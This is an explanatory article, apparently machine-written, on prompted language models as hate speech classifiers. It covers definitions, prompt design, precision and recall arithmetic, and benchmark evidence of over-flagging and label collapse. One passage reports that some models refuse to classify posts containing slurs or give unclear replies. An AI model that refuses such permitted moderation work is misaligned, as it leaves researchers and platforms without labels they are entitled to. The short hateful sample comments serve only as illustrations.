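# Hate speech classification with prompted language models: over-flagging, low precision and the effect of few-shot prompts

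## How a language model is prompted to label hate speech

Hate speech classification is the task of deciding whether a text, usually a social media comment, attacks people because of who they are. Platforms use classifiers to select posts for removal or human review, and researchers use them to estimate how much hate speech circulates. Until recently, building a classifier meant gathering thousands of labelled comments and training a model on them. Large language models are trained first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then to follow instructions, so a user can instead describe the task in plain words, paste in a comment and read the answer.

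A prompted classifier is a general language model that is given its labelling task in a prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers it acquired in training). Setting one up takes minutes, and changing the policy only requires editing one sentence. In *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021) gave an early OpenAI model instructions but no examples. It got 56% of answers right on a test where half the comments were racist or sexist, which is little better than chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a 2026 commercial model can still catch nearly all the hateful posts in a test while flagging just as many posts that are not hateful.

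### What counts as hate speech

A common definition of hate speech is an attack on a person or group because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements. They treat four as essential: a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and some characteristic attributed to the target's group.

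Definitions differ most over who can be a target. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted attacks on political groups as hate speech in *HateDay*, a dataset of randomly sampled tweets, and these attacks made up 66% of the hate in their German sample. The Dynamic dataset, which contains comments that people wrote to fool classifiers, excludes attacks on people for being men, white or heterosexual. The same comment can therefore be correctly labelled hateful in one dataset and not hateful in another. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hate Speech Criteria* that developers should set the scope of the definition according to their goal and exact task.

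Offensive language is the category most easily confused with hate speech. It covers insults, profanity and threats that do not target anyone for a protected characteristic. "You are an idiot and so is your brother" is offensive, while "people of that faith are all idiots" is hateful. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) counts an insulting comment as hateful only if it appeals, openly or by implication, to at least one protected characteristic. The split into hateful, offensive and neither became standard after *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) applied it to about 25,000 tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon. Most of the coders judged 76% of the tweets offensive and only 5% hateful. Slurs in quoted rap lyrics or between friends were typical of the offensive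 tweets.

Hate speech can also contain no rude words. Implicit hate uses irony, stereotypes or coded language, as in "funny how things go missing since that family from abroad moved in". In the dataset from *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), 66% of the hateful tweets were explicit and 20% were implicit. The annotators could not settle on either label for the remaining 14%.

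Some comments contain hateful words but oppose them, such as "He called refugees vermin, and nobody in the room objected. Shameful." *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of short test sentences in several languages, labels these denouncements as non-hateful, whether they quote the hate or refer to it. A classifier therefore has to consider how the writer uses the words. If it looks only for the words, it will flag some non-hateful comments and miss some hateful ones.

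### From prompt to label

A prompt for this task has an instruction, then perhaps a definition, then perhaps some labelled examples, and finally the comment. A zero-shot prompt has no labelled examples. Here is a short one:

> Decide whether the comment is hate speech. Hate speech attacks a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or disability. Rudeness without such an attack does not count. Reply with 1 for hate speech or 0 for anything else, and write nothing more.
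>
> Comment: The referee was a useless clown tonight.
>
> Label:

The right answer is 0, since being a referee is not a protected characteristic. A few-shot prompt keeps the instruction and puts a small number of labelled examples, called demonstrations, ahead of the comment:

> Decide whether the comment is hate speech. Reply with 1 for hate speech or 0 for anything else, and write nothing more.
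>
> Comment: People of that faith are all liars and should leave our town.
> Label: 1
>
> Comment: Whoever runs this bus company is an idiot.
> Label: 0
>
> Comment: The referee was a useless clown tonight.
> Label:

The demonstrations are text placed before the point where the model writes its answer. They affect the answer only because the model predicts each word from all the text before it. They do not train the model in the ordinary sense, since they leave the model itself unchanged.

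Prompts in published experiments are similar. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, gave the model only the task and the two class names in one condition, and added each dataset's own definition in another. They also wrote a general definition that exempts attacks the author quotes or reports without endorsing. The prompt in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) contains a one-line definition and a question about how people are likely to label the text, which is slightly different from asking whether the text is hateful. Zubair, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, worked on Urdu written in Latin script. They asked for a 1 or a 0 and forbade answers such as "neutral" or "mixed". Their few-shot version added five examples of each class, formatted as earlier user messages with the model's replies. Their label 1 means "toxic" and covers offensive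 language as well as hate, so their scores do not measure hate speech detection alone.

The simpler of two ways to get a label from a language model is to let it generate text and read the word it produces. That word may not be one of the permitted labels. When Chiu and colleagues gave GPT-3 three demonstrations (one sexist, one racist, one neither) and no instruction, it produced 143 different answers, including "vegan", "brave" and "I'm a robot". A one-line instruction naming the three options cut the answers outside these options to 3 out of 2,400. At a "temperature" above zero, the model draws its next word at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities, so the same comment may get different labels on different runs. For this reason, Chiu and colleagues ran each comment 100 times in some of their tests.

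The other way is to skip generation and read the probabilities. Before it produces a word, the model computes a probability for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Suppose the token "1" has probability *p*₁ and the token "0" has probability *p*₀. Ignoring all other tokens, the hate score is

*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₀)

and the usual rule flags the comment when *s* is above 0.5. With *p*₁ = 0.48 and *p*₀ = 0.32 the score is 0.6, and the comment is flagged by a narrow margin that the single word "1" would have hidden. Paschalides and colleagues read answers from two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, in this way, using the letters A and B. From the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol they took a label in a fixed data format, which rules out stray answers but yields no score.

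### The fine-tuned alternative

A fine-tuned classifier also starts from a pretrained model, but its developers train the weights further on labelled examples of the task. In the version that *xList-Hate* (2026) uses as a baseline, the developers add a small layer, called a classification head, which turns the model's numerical summary of a comment into a score for each class, so the classifier doesn't generate text. Training adjusts the head and the model together until the output matches the labels.

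The user then picks a cut-off. The field experiment in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) used a fine-tuned model to give Nigerian posts a hate score from 0 to 1, and counted a post as hateful only if it scored above 0.9. A high cut-off misses more hateful posts but raises fewer false alarms. Users of prompted classifiers often can't set a cut-off. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Twitter, measured the errors of trained models at every possible cut-off, but had only one result per language for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 because it gave each tweet a single label.

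A fine-tuned classifier needs labelled data, and what it learns depends on what that data contains. When Paschalides and colleagues tested classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, scores dropped by as much as 54 points out of 100.

### Where the reference labels come from

Scoring either kind of classifier requires a set of comments with reference labels, which people assign and researchers treat as correct. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues recruited three annotators per language or country and had them practise on batches of 100 posts until their agreement passed a set threshold. All three then labelled the same 20,000 tweets, and the majority label became the reference label. They were unanimous on 93.4% of tweets, in large part because most tweets are neither hateful nor offensive and are therefore easy to agree on.

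People agree far less on the comments that matter here. Davidson and colleagues had at least three coders label each tweet. A majority called 5% of the tweets hateful, but the coders were unanimous on only 1.3%, so at least one coder disagreed with roughly three in four of the "hateful" labels. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports more than twice as much disagreement on posts that mention a social group (0.30 on average) as on posts that do not (0.13). Some disagreement comes from carelessness and some from honest differences of opinion. *Multilingual HateCheck* reports that its language experts attributed the vast majority of disagreements on their test sentences to annotators failing to follow explicit guidelines. Some of what counts as classifier error therefore reflects doubt about the reference label, and no classifier should be expected to match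 the labels perfectly.

Test sets also contain far more hate than ordinary social media. In the Twitter audit, Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages, or about three in every 1,000. Because random samples contain so little hate, dataset builders search for comments with hateful keywords or write test cases themselves. In the four test sets that Paschalides and colleagues used, the hateful share ranges from 24% to 69%. Precision depends on how common hate is, so it will usually be lower on a real feed than on such a test set.

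### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier labels 100 comments, of which 10 are hateful according to the reference labels. Every comment falls into one of four cells, which together form the confusion matrix:

| Reference label | Classifier: hateful | Classifier: not hateful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful | 9 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
| Not hateful | 18 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 90 |
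| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of all comments that are hateful: 10/100, or 10%.
- Flag rate is the share of all comments that the classifier labels hateful: 27/100, or 27%.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful: 9/27, or 33%.
- Recall is the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags: 9/10, or 90%.
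- The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful comments that it flags: 18/90, or 20%.

The classifier's 18 false alarms are one in five of the harmless comments, which is its false positive rate. They are also two in three of all the comments it flags, so its precision is one in three.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 0.49 for the hateful class and 0.88 for the non-hateful class. Macro-F1, which many hate speech papers report, is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, in this case 0.68.

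### Low precision, over-flagging and label collapse

People who complain that a model "flags everything" may mean any of three things, and the table helps to keep them apart.

Low precision means that a large share of the flags are wrong, which can happen even when the classifier doesn't flag too many comments. If it had flagged 10 of the 100 comments and 3 of those 10 were hateful, precision would be only 30%, even though the flag rate would exactly match the 10% prevalence.

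Over-flagging means flagging a share of comments well above the share that are hateful, such as 27% against 10%. This limits precision. If a classifier flags 27 of 100 comments and only 10 are hateful, at most 10 flags can be correct, so precision cannot exceed 37% even with perfect recall. The limit is higher where hate is common. A classifier that flags 80 of 100 comments when 60 are hateful can reach 75% precision.

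GPT-5.6 Luna over-flagged posts and had low precision in tests by Paschalides and colleagues. On HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, its recall was 94% and its precision 49%. About 31% of the posts are hateful, so these figures imply that Luna flagged about 59% of them all. GPT-6 Sol over-flagged much less on the same posts, but its precision was 64%, so more than a third of its flags were still wrong. Its recall was 78%, which implies that it flagged about 38% of the posts.

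Label collapse means giving all or nearly all comments the same label regardless of their content. When it happens, recall and the false positive rate are both close to 100% or both close to zero. Luna's rates are far from this pattern. It flagged 94% of the hateful posts and, by the same arithmetic, roughly 44% of the others. Qwen3.5-2B did collapse in the same study, on a set of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments of which 24% were hateful. Its recall was 99.9%, and its macro-F1 of 0.220 implies that it also flagged about 98% of the non-hateful comments. Flagging every comment would have given a macro-F1 of 0.196, and flagging none would have given 0.431.

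A classifier can therefore collapse to either label. One that labels every comment 0 produces no false positives but detects no hate speech, and on a feed where hate speech is rare, almost all of its labels are correct.

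## What precision, recall and F1 reveal and hide

### How precision depends on prevalence

A classifier can have a precision of 95% on one set of comments and 5% on another while making errors at exactly the same rates. Let *p* be the prevalence, *R* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Hateful comments are a share *p* of the total, and the classifier flags a fraction *R* of them, which gives *pR*. The other 1 − *p* are not hateful, and it flags a fraction *f* of those, which gives (1 − *p*)*f*. Adding the two gives the flag rate, and precision is the hateful part of it:

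flag rate = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*f*

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within one class, so they do not change with prevalence, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes. Precision does change because it depends on both classes. The table shows one classifier, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, at three prevalences: a balanced test set, a set with 9% hate, and the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter. The sixth column gives kappa, a measure of agreement explained below.

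| Prevalence | Flag rate | Precision | F1 (hateful) | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 9% | 12.7% | 64% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 94.6% |
| 0.29% | 5.2% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 95.0% |

In the last row, 290 of every 100,000 posts are hateful. The classifier flags 261 of them, along with about 4,986 of the 99,710 others. It therefore flags about 5% of all posts, 18 times the share that are hateful. Although accuracy is highest in this row, about 19 in 20 flags are wrong.

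Dividing right flags by wrong flags gives a shortcut:

right flags / wrong flags = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *R*/*f*

Here *R*/*f*, the ratio of recall to false positive rate, is 18, so a balanced test set gives 18 correct flags for each wrong one. When only 0.29% of posts are hateful, there are 344 harmless posts for each hateful one, and *R*/*f* would have to reach 344 for half the flags to be correct. With recall still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 20 harmless posts to one in 382, or about 0.26%. Few test sets are large enough to confirm such a rate. One with 1,000 harmless comments would produce two or three false alarms, too few for a reliable estimate.

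Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how prevalence affects precision with a detector that uses sudden moves in stock-index futures to identify economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked the results against official calendars. Precision was 100% where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% did, and 18% where about 10% did. Averaging the first two results would predict 95.5% for the last set, whereas the formula gives 17.7%. They calculated a false positive rate of 36%, but a set made up almost entirely of real events gives the detector few chances to raise a false alarm. For the same reason, a test set of mostly hateful comments provides little evidence of how a classifier treats harmless ones.

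The formula assumes that *R* and *f* stay the same across datasets. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, caution that they rarely do in real data. If the harmless half of a test set consists of insults and quoted slurs, *f* will probably be higher there than on a feed full of football scores. The formula therefore gives only a first estimate for a new feed. That estimate is still a better guide than the precision measured on the old set, which does not carry over to new data, as Opitz (2024) explains in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*.

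### The classifier that always answers "hateful"

A classifier that flags every comment has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence of hate speech, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). On a balanced test set this is 0.67, while flipping a coin for each comment would score about 0.50. A useful classifier that catches two thirds of the hate speech, with two thirds of its flags correct, would also score 0.67, so F1 alone does not distinguish it from one that flags everything.

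Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the problem is general. Suppose a classifier cannot tell hateful comments from others and flags *c* comments at random from a set with *a* hateful ones. If *p* is the share of comments that are hateful, on average *cp* of the flags are right, which gives an expected F1 of 2*cp*/(*a* + *c*). This rises with every extra flag, so the classifier maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare hate is. Choosing a prompt by its F1 on a test set with plenty of hate therefore favours prompts that over-flag. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, compared prompts for detecting implicit hate and found that the best F1 could come with a large gap between precision and recall.

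F1 leaves out true negatives, so it can stay the same when the false positive rate changes. Baygin and colleagues held true positives at 90 and false negatives and false positives at 10 each, then raised true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.90, although the false positive rate fell from 100% to 0.1%.

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the hateful and non-hateful classes. The always-hateful classifier has an F1 of zero for non-hateful comments, so its macro-F1 on a balanced test is 0.33. But the macro-F1 of a classifier that gives every comment the same label depends on the prevalence of hate, *p*. It is *p*/(1 + *p*) if the classifier flags everything and (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*) if it flags nothing. At 0.29% prevalence, a classifier that flags nothing scores 0.499, close to the 0.53 in the last row of the table for a classifier that catches 90% of the hate.

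In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), language models had to predict when a facilitator would step into an online discussion. The small model OLMo7B had a recall of 98.8%, a precision of 25.1% and an F1 of 0.401, but its F1 for the negative class was 0.000. For a test of 335 comments, these figures fit only one confusion matrix: 84 true positives, 250 false positives, one false negative and no true negatives. OLMo7B flagged every comment except one, which it should also have flagged. Flagging all of them would have given a slightly higher F1 of 0.405. The larger Qwen32B flagged too few of the same comments, about 20, and caught 2 of the 85 positive cases.

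Accuracy similarly fails to show when a classifier labels almost everything "not hateful". In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o classified 133 Bluesky posts with 97.7% accuracy. It found one of the three hateful posts and wrongly flagged one other. A classifier that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy.

### Thresholds and the precision-recall curve

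All these figures describe a classifier at one cut-off. If the classifier gives each comment a score, the user can move the cut-off and trade recall against precision. Baygin and colleagues show this with 2,000 constructed cases, 10% of them positive. In the last column, a miss is assumed to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Cut-off | Flag rate | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
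|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.568 | 11% | 78% | 70% | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| 0.500 | 14% | 82% | 60% | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| 0.280 | 27% | 95% | 35% | 0.515 | 274.0 |

A precision-recall curve shows precision and recall at every possible cut-off. It plots one against the other as the cut-off moves down past each comment, from the highest score to the lowest. Recall never falls as the cut-off drops, while precision tends to fall unevenly. At the lowest cut-off the classifier flags every comment, so recall is 1 and precision equals the prevalence. A random ranking gives a flat line at that height (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). A precision of 35% is therefore worse than chance on a balanced test set but far better than chance where 1% of comments are hateful.

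A prompted classifier that answers only yes or no doesn't produce a score for ranking posts, so it gives a single point on the precision-recall graph. On HateXplain, GPT-5.6 Luna had higher recall than GPT-6 Sol but lower precision. These two points can't show whether Sol is better at telling hate from other speech, or is equally good at it and has a higher threshold for flagging posts.

When a model's token probabilities are available, they can serve as the score. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) does this for medical findings. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) chooses the cut-off on separate validation data to meet a target for precision, recall or cost.

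The scores can be too bunched together for a cut-off to give much control. When *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) searched for the best cut-offs on yes-or-no probabilities, many lay close to 0 or 1, because the models put nearly all the probability on one answer. In such a case, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 would change few labels. Another option is to ask the model several times, with different prompts or examples, and use the share of answers that agree as the score. Zhang and colleagues found this coarser, since five runs can only give majorities of 3/5, 4/5 or 5/5.

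### Recovering figures that a paper leaves out

Papers often give precision, recall and accuracy but no flag rate or false positive rate. Those three figures are usually enough to work out the rest. Write *P* for precision and *A* for accuracy. The classifier's errors are its misses, *p*(1 − *R*), plus its false alarms, which are all flags minus the right ones, *pR*/*P* − *pR*. Together they equal 1 − *A*, and solving for *p* gives

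*p* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

flag rate = *pR*/*P*

*f* = (flag rate − *pR*) / (1 − *p*)

von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested prompted models on 868 German posts, asking whether each broke a criminal law against incitement to hatred. With a short prompt, DeepSeek V3 had a precision of 0.28, a recall of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.77. The prevalence is then 0.23/2.57, or about 9%. The flag rate is 0.089/0.28, or 32%, and the false positive rate is 0.23/0.91, or 25%. A recall of 100% with a precision of 28% might suggest collapse, but DeepSeek V3 let through three quarters of the harmless posts. Had it flagged everything, both precision and accuracy would have been 9%.

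Rounding makes the recovered prevalence uncertain. In this example it could lie anywhere between 8.5% and 9.4%, which is close enough. With a reported accuracy of 0.98, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, and the recovered prevalence would be correspondingly uncertain. The three figures must also come from the same set of predictions. Baygin and colleagues show that scores averaged over several test runs can give a wrong prevalence, or look impossible even when they are correct.

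If the numbers of hateful and non-hateful comments are known, two suitable scores, such as precision and recall, determine the whole confusion matrix, so any other reported score can be checked against them. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this into a software test that searches for whole-number counts matching the published scores. If no such counts exist, either the scores or the description of the experiment must be wrong.

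### Which figures a study should report

Publishing a confusion matrix, which has only four numbers, makes this reconstruction unnecessary. Von Cossel published one for every model and prompt, but many researchers don't. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) examined 2,456 published results on predicting software defects, and about a third came with too little information to rebuild the matrix. The matrix also shows how many hateful comments the test contained. GPT-4o's recall of 33% on the Bluesky posts, for example, was calculated from only three hateful comments.

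Reporting the flag rate alongside the prevalence makes over-flagging easy to see. Macro-F1 is useful if the study also gives the scores for flagging everything and flagging nothing on the same data. The study should also give its formula for macro-F1, because Opitz found two different measures in use under that name, and their scores can differ by as much as 0.5. He checked 42 overview papers for shared tasks (research competitions), and fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure.

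Cohen's kappa is a good alarm for collapse. It compares accuracy with *C*, the agreement that chance alone would produce given the prevalence and the flag rate *q*:

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *C* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If a classifier flags everything, *q* is 1, so *C* and *A* both equal *p* and kappa is zero. Kappa is also zero if a classifier flags nothing, at any prevalence.

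Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that kappa shrinks when one class is rare, and that it was designed to compare two raters, not to score a classifier against the truth. Kappa does fall in the first table, from 0.85 to 0.09, while *R* and *f* stay fixed. The second objection is weaker for hate speech, where the "truth" is a majority vote among raters who often disagree.

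They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of recall and 1 − *f*. It is 0.5 for a classifier that flags everything or nothing, and it does not depend on prevalence, which makes it well suited to comparing classifiers tested on different data. But for the same reason, it can hide low precision. The classifier in the first table has a balanced accuracy of 0.925 in every row, including the one where 19 flags in 20 are wrong. A study that reports balanced accuracy should also give precision at a realistic prevalence.

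### When low precision is acceptable

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to a flagged post. Baygin and colleagues distinguish screening, where misses are the more serious errors, from confirmation, where false alarms are. A classifier is used for screening when human reviewers check the posts it flags, but deleting those posts automatically treats them as already confirmed.

At 0.29% prevalence, the example classifier raises 4,986 false alarms to catch 261 hateful posts, or about 19 for each. Using it is therefore better than doing nothing only if missing a hateful post is more than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to defend when a false alarm takes up a few seconds of a reviewer's time, and much harder when it removes someone's legitimate post. In the cut-off table, when a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the cut-off with the lowest precision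 and F1 has the lowest weighted total of errors.

Reviewers' time is limited, however, and the flag rate determines how much of it a classifier uses. Tonneau and colleagues drew their Twitter samples from 375 million public tweets posted in one day. A flag rate of 5.2% would have sent nearly 20 million of them for review. If the classifier scores each tweet, reviewers can start with those most likely to be hate speech and stop when time runs out, but yes-or-no labels give them no way to rank the flagged tweets.

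A second classifier can shorten the queue. Von Cossel suggests using a simple prompt as a high-volume screen, followed by a stricter method and then expert review. After the first pass in the example, prevalence in the queue is 5% instead of 0.29%. A second classifier with the same error rates would raise precision to about 49% and lower overall recall to 81% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two prompts to the same model are likely to share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

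Screening also fails if recall is low, because nobody reads the posts that the classifier doesn't flag. The Bluesky study used two models in turn to reduce 2,000 widely shared posts to 12, which people then read. Six were false alarms, three were borderline and three were clearly hateful. Rejecting six posts by hand takes little effort, so the researchers were more concerned about how much hate the models had missed. They could not determine this from their validation set, which contained only three hateful posts.

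Low precision does the most damage when researchers treat unchecked flags as data. If they used the example classifier's flag rate to estimate how much hate there is, they would get 5.2% instead of 0.29%. Collot and colleagues show that a classifier also shrinks any difference in prevalence, multiplying it by *R* − *f*, here 0.85. The remaining difference is small compared with the false alarms, so if hate on the platform doubled to 0.58%, the flag rate would only rise from 5.2% to 5.5%.

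## Benchmark tests of how often prompted models over-flag

Tests on labelled datasets show how often prompted models over-flag, but few papers report a flag rate, so readers usually have to calculate it. On a balanced test set, the flag rate is 0.5 × recall / precision.

### Early tests on implicit hate

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three were in wide use in early 2024. They used three datasets: Latent Hatred (tweets), SBIC (posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) and ToxiGen (machine-written statements). They removed every text that contained profanity, so that the remaining hate was implicit. They then sampled 1,200 texts each from Latent Hatred and SBIC, and 260 from ToxiGen. Half of each sample was hateful.

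Every prompt contained six demonstrations in random order, three of each class. The question took one of five forms: a plain yes or no; a choice between "A: Yes" and "B: No"; a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral"; a yes or no followed by an explanation; and a yes or no followed by the name of the target. The table gives the lowest and highest flag rates across the five forms, calculated from the published precision and recall. The correct flag rate is 50% in every cell.

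| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 47–78% | 47–67% | 46–57% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 66–99% | 52–100% | 8–59% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41–54% | 41–49% | 46–48% |

Mixtral over-flagged most. On Latent Hatred, its recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points, depending on the prompt, and it flagged 99% of the tweets with the fill-in-the-blank prompt. With the A-or-B prompt, it flagged every SBIC post, which is label collapse in the strict sense. GPT-3.5 flagged slightly too few texts in 14 of its 15 combinations of prompt and dataset.

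Zhang and colleagues attribute the better results on ToxiGen to differences in the datasets' non-hateful texts. Those in Latent Hatred and SBIC often mention a minority group together with an unpleasant subject, as in the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". Those in ToxiGen are blander, such as one about nineteenth-century Muslim migration and another about the relief of confiding in someone. On this account, the models react to the group and the unpleasant subject even when the writer expresses no hostility.

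The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of examples, since Zhang and colleagues did not take one set of texts and vary only the mention of a group. The explanation also doesn't account for Mixtral's oddest result. The A-or-B prompt that led Mixtral to flag every SBIC post led it to flag only 8% of ToxiGen, about 21 of 260 statements. All of those flags were correct, but Mixtral missed 84% of the hateful statements. Sensitivity to groups and subjects would not produce so many misses.

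LLaMA-2-7b's results on Latent Hatred show how over-flagging can raise F1. The model got its best F1, 0.72, with the fill-in-the-blank prompt, when it flagged 78% of the tweets, including 63% of the harmless ones. With the prompt that asked for an explanation, it flagged 47% of the tweets and had an F1 of 0.63, below the 0.67 a classifier would get by flagging everything. Accuracy was almost the same with the two prompts, at 65% and 64%. The choice of prompt mainly changed how readily the model answered "hateful" and had little effect on how well it told hateful tweets from harmless ones.

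### The same models on other datasets

A year later, Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), in *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, measured over-flagging directly. For each label they took the number of times a model used it, subtracted the number of times it was correct to use it, and divided by the latter. A score of +100% means that the model used the label twice as often as it should have. They tested four models with zero-shot prompts on seven English datasets. Multiplying their scores by the share of abusive comments gives these flag rates for the four datasets with two labels:

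| Dataset and positive label | Abusive share | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5 XL | OPT-IML 1.3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Civil-Comments (toxic) | 8% | 49% | 15% | 5% | 17% |
| HASOC-2019 (hateful or offensive) | 25% | 26% | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| OLID (offensive) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 17% | 15% |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 43% | 49% | 36% | 43% | 20% |

LLaMA-2-Chat flagged about six times as many comments as it should have in the first dataset (+508%). Its F1 score there implies a precision of about 14%. On HASOC-2019, it flagged almost exactly the right number. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML mostly flagged too few.

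Zhang, Hangya and Fraser conclude that models trained on human feedback (LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5) over-predict abuse, while models trained only on instructions under-predict it. Their averages support this, at +139% for LLaMA-2-Chat and +21% for GPT-3.5, but both depend heavily on Civil-Comments, the dataset in which abuse is rarest. Without it, the averages fall to about +16% and −1%. The measure divides excess flags by the number of abusive comments, so it magnifies the excess when abuse is rare. But rare abuse is the relevant case for a platform, and both models did over-flag on Civil-Comments, where LLaMA-2-Chat wrongly flagged about 45% of the non-toxic comments and GPT-3.5 about 11%.

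These results may also overstate how well the models would perform with a single untested prompt. For each model, the researchers tried several wordings and label orders and kept the prompt with the best average macro-F1 on separate development data.

Whether a model over-flags also depends on which labels count as a flag. HateXplain sorts posts into normal, offensive and hate speech. GPT-3.5 labelled about 13% of them hate speech, compared with 31% in the reference labels; about 74% offensive, compared with 29%; and one in eight normal, compared with 41%. A platform that acted only on the hate speech label would have found GPT-3.5 too lenient, while one that acted on both the hate speech and offensive labels would have removed nearly nine posts in ten. On the Davidson dataset, where about 6% of the tweets are hateful, all four models labelled too many tweets as hate speech, between 9% and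 20%.

Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I’m just an AI*, ran a broader comparison on SBIC, using three zero-shot prompts to ask sixteen models whether posts were offensive. Of the 4,347 posts in the main test, 55% were offensive. The averages over the three prompts imply that Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Vicuna-33B flagged roughly 78% to 86% of the posts, while Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2-7B flagged about 15%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came within two percentage points of the correct share. Models of the same size could err in opposite directions, as Falcon-7B and Vicuna-7B did, and so could models of the same family, as Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-33B did.

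LLaMA-2-7B's recall was 19% in this test, compared with between 76% and 93% on SBIC posts in the 2024 tests by Zhang and colleagues. Unlike those tests, this one asked about offensiveness instead of hate speech, used a prompt with no demonstrations, and kept profanity in the posts. The comparison can't show which of these changes mattered, but it does show that the same model can over-flag in one set-up and miss most offensive posts in another.

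Refusals and unclear replies complicate the counts. Nearly 80% of LLaMA-2-13B's replies fitted neither label, and many models sometimes declined to answer or gave both labels. Dönmez and colleagues kept such replies as a third category, so each one given to an offensive post lowered recall. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser excluded them. A model that refuses to classify posts containing slurs will therefore look lenient in the first study but may look normal in the second.

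### Tests of newer models

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) are among the few researchers who report the flag rate itself. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, they tested three open models of similar size on whole datasets, one sentence at a time. The first dataset, IHC, is the one Zhang and colleagues sampled under the name Latent Hatred.

| Dataset and label | Harmful share | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
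|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IHC (hate speech) | 38% | 71% | 70% | 46% |
| OffensEval (offensive) | 33% | 69% | 59% | 47% |
| JigsawToxic (toxic) | 11% | 37% | 37% | 22% |

Every model flagged too much on every dataset, even with careful prompts. The toxicity prompt, for example, includes a definition, four labelled examples, a reminder that polite disagreement is not toxic, and an instruction to answer "no" when unsure. Llama-3-8B still flagged more than three times as many comments as were toxic, with 98% recall and 28% precision.

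On IHC, Llama-3-8B caught 89% of the hateful sentences with a precision of 48%, while Qwen2.5 caught 71% with a precision of 59%. Their false positive rates work out to about 60% and 31%. The gap in false positive rates is larger than the gap in recall, so Qwen2.5 separated the two classes somewhat better as well as applying a stricter threshold.

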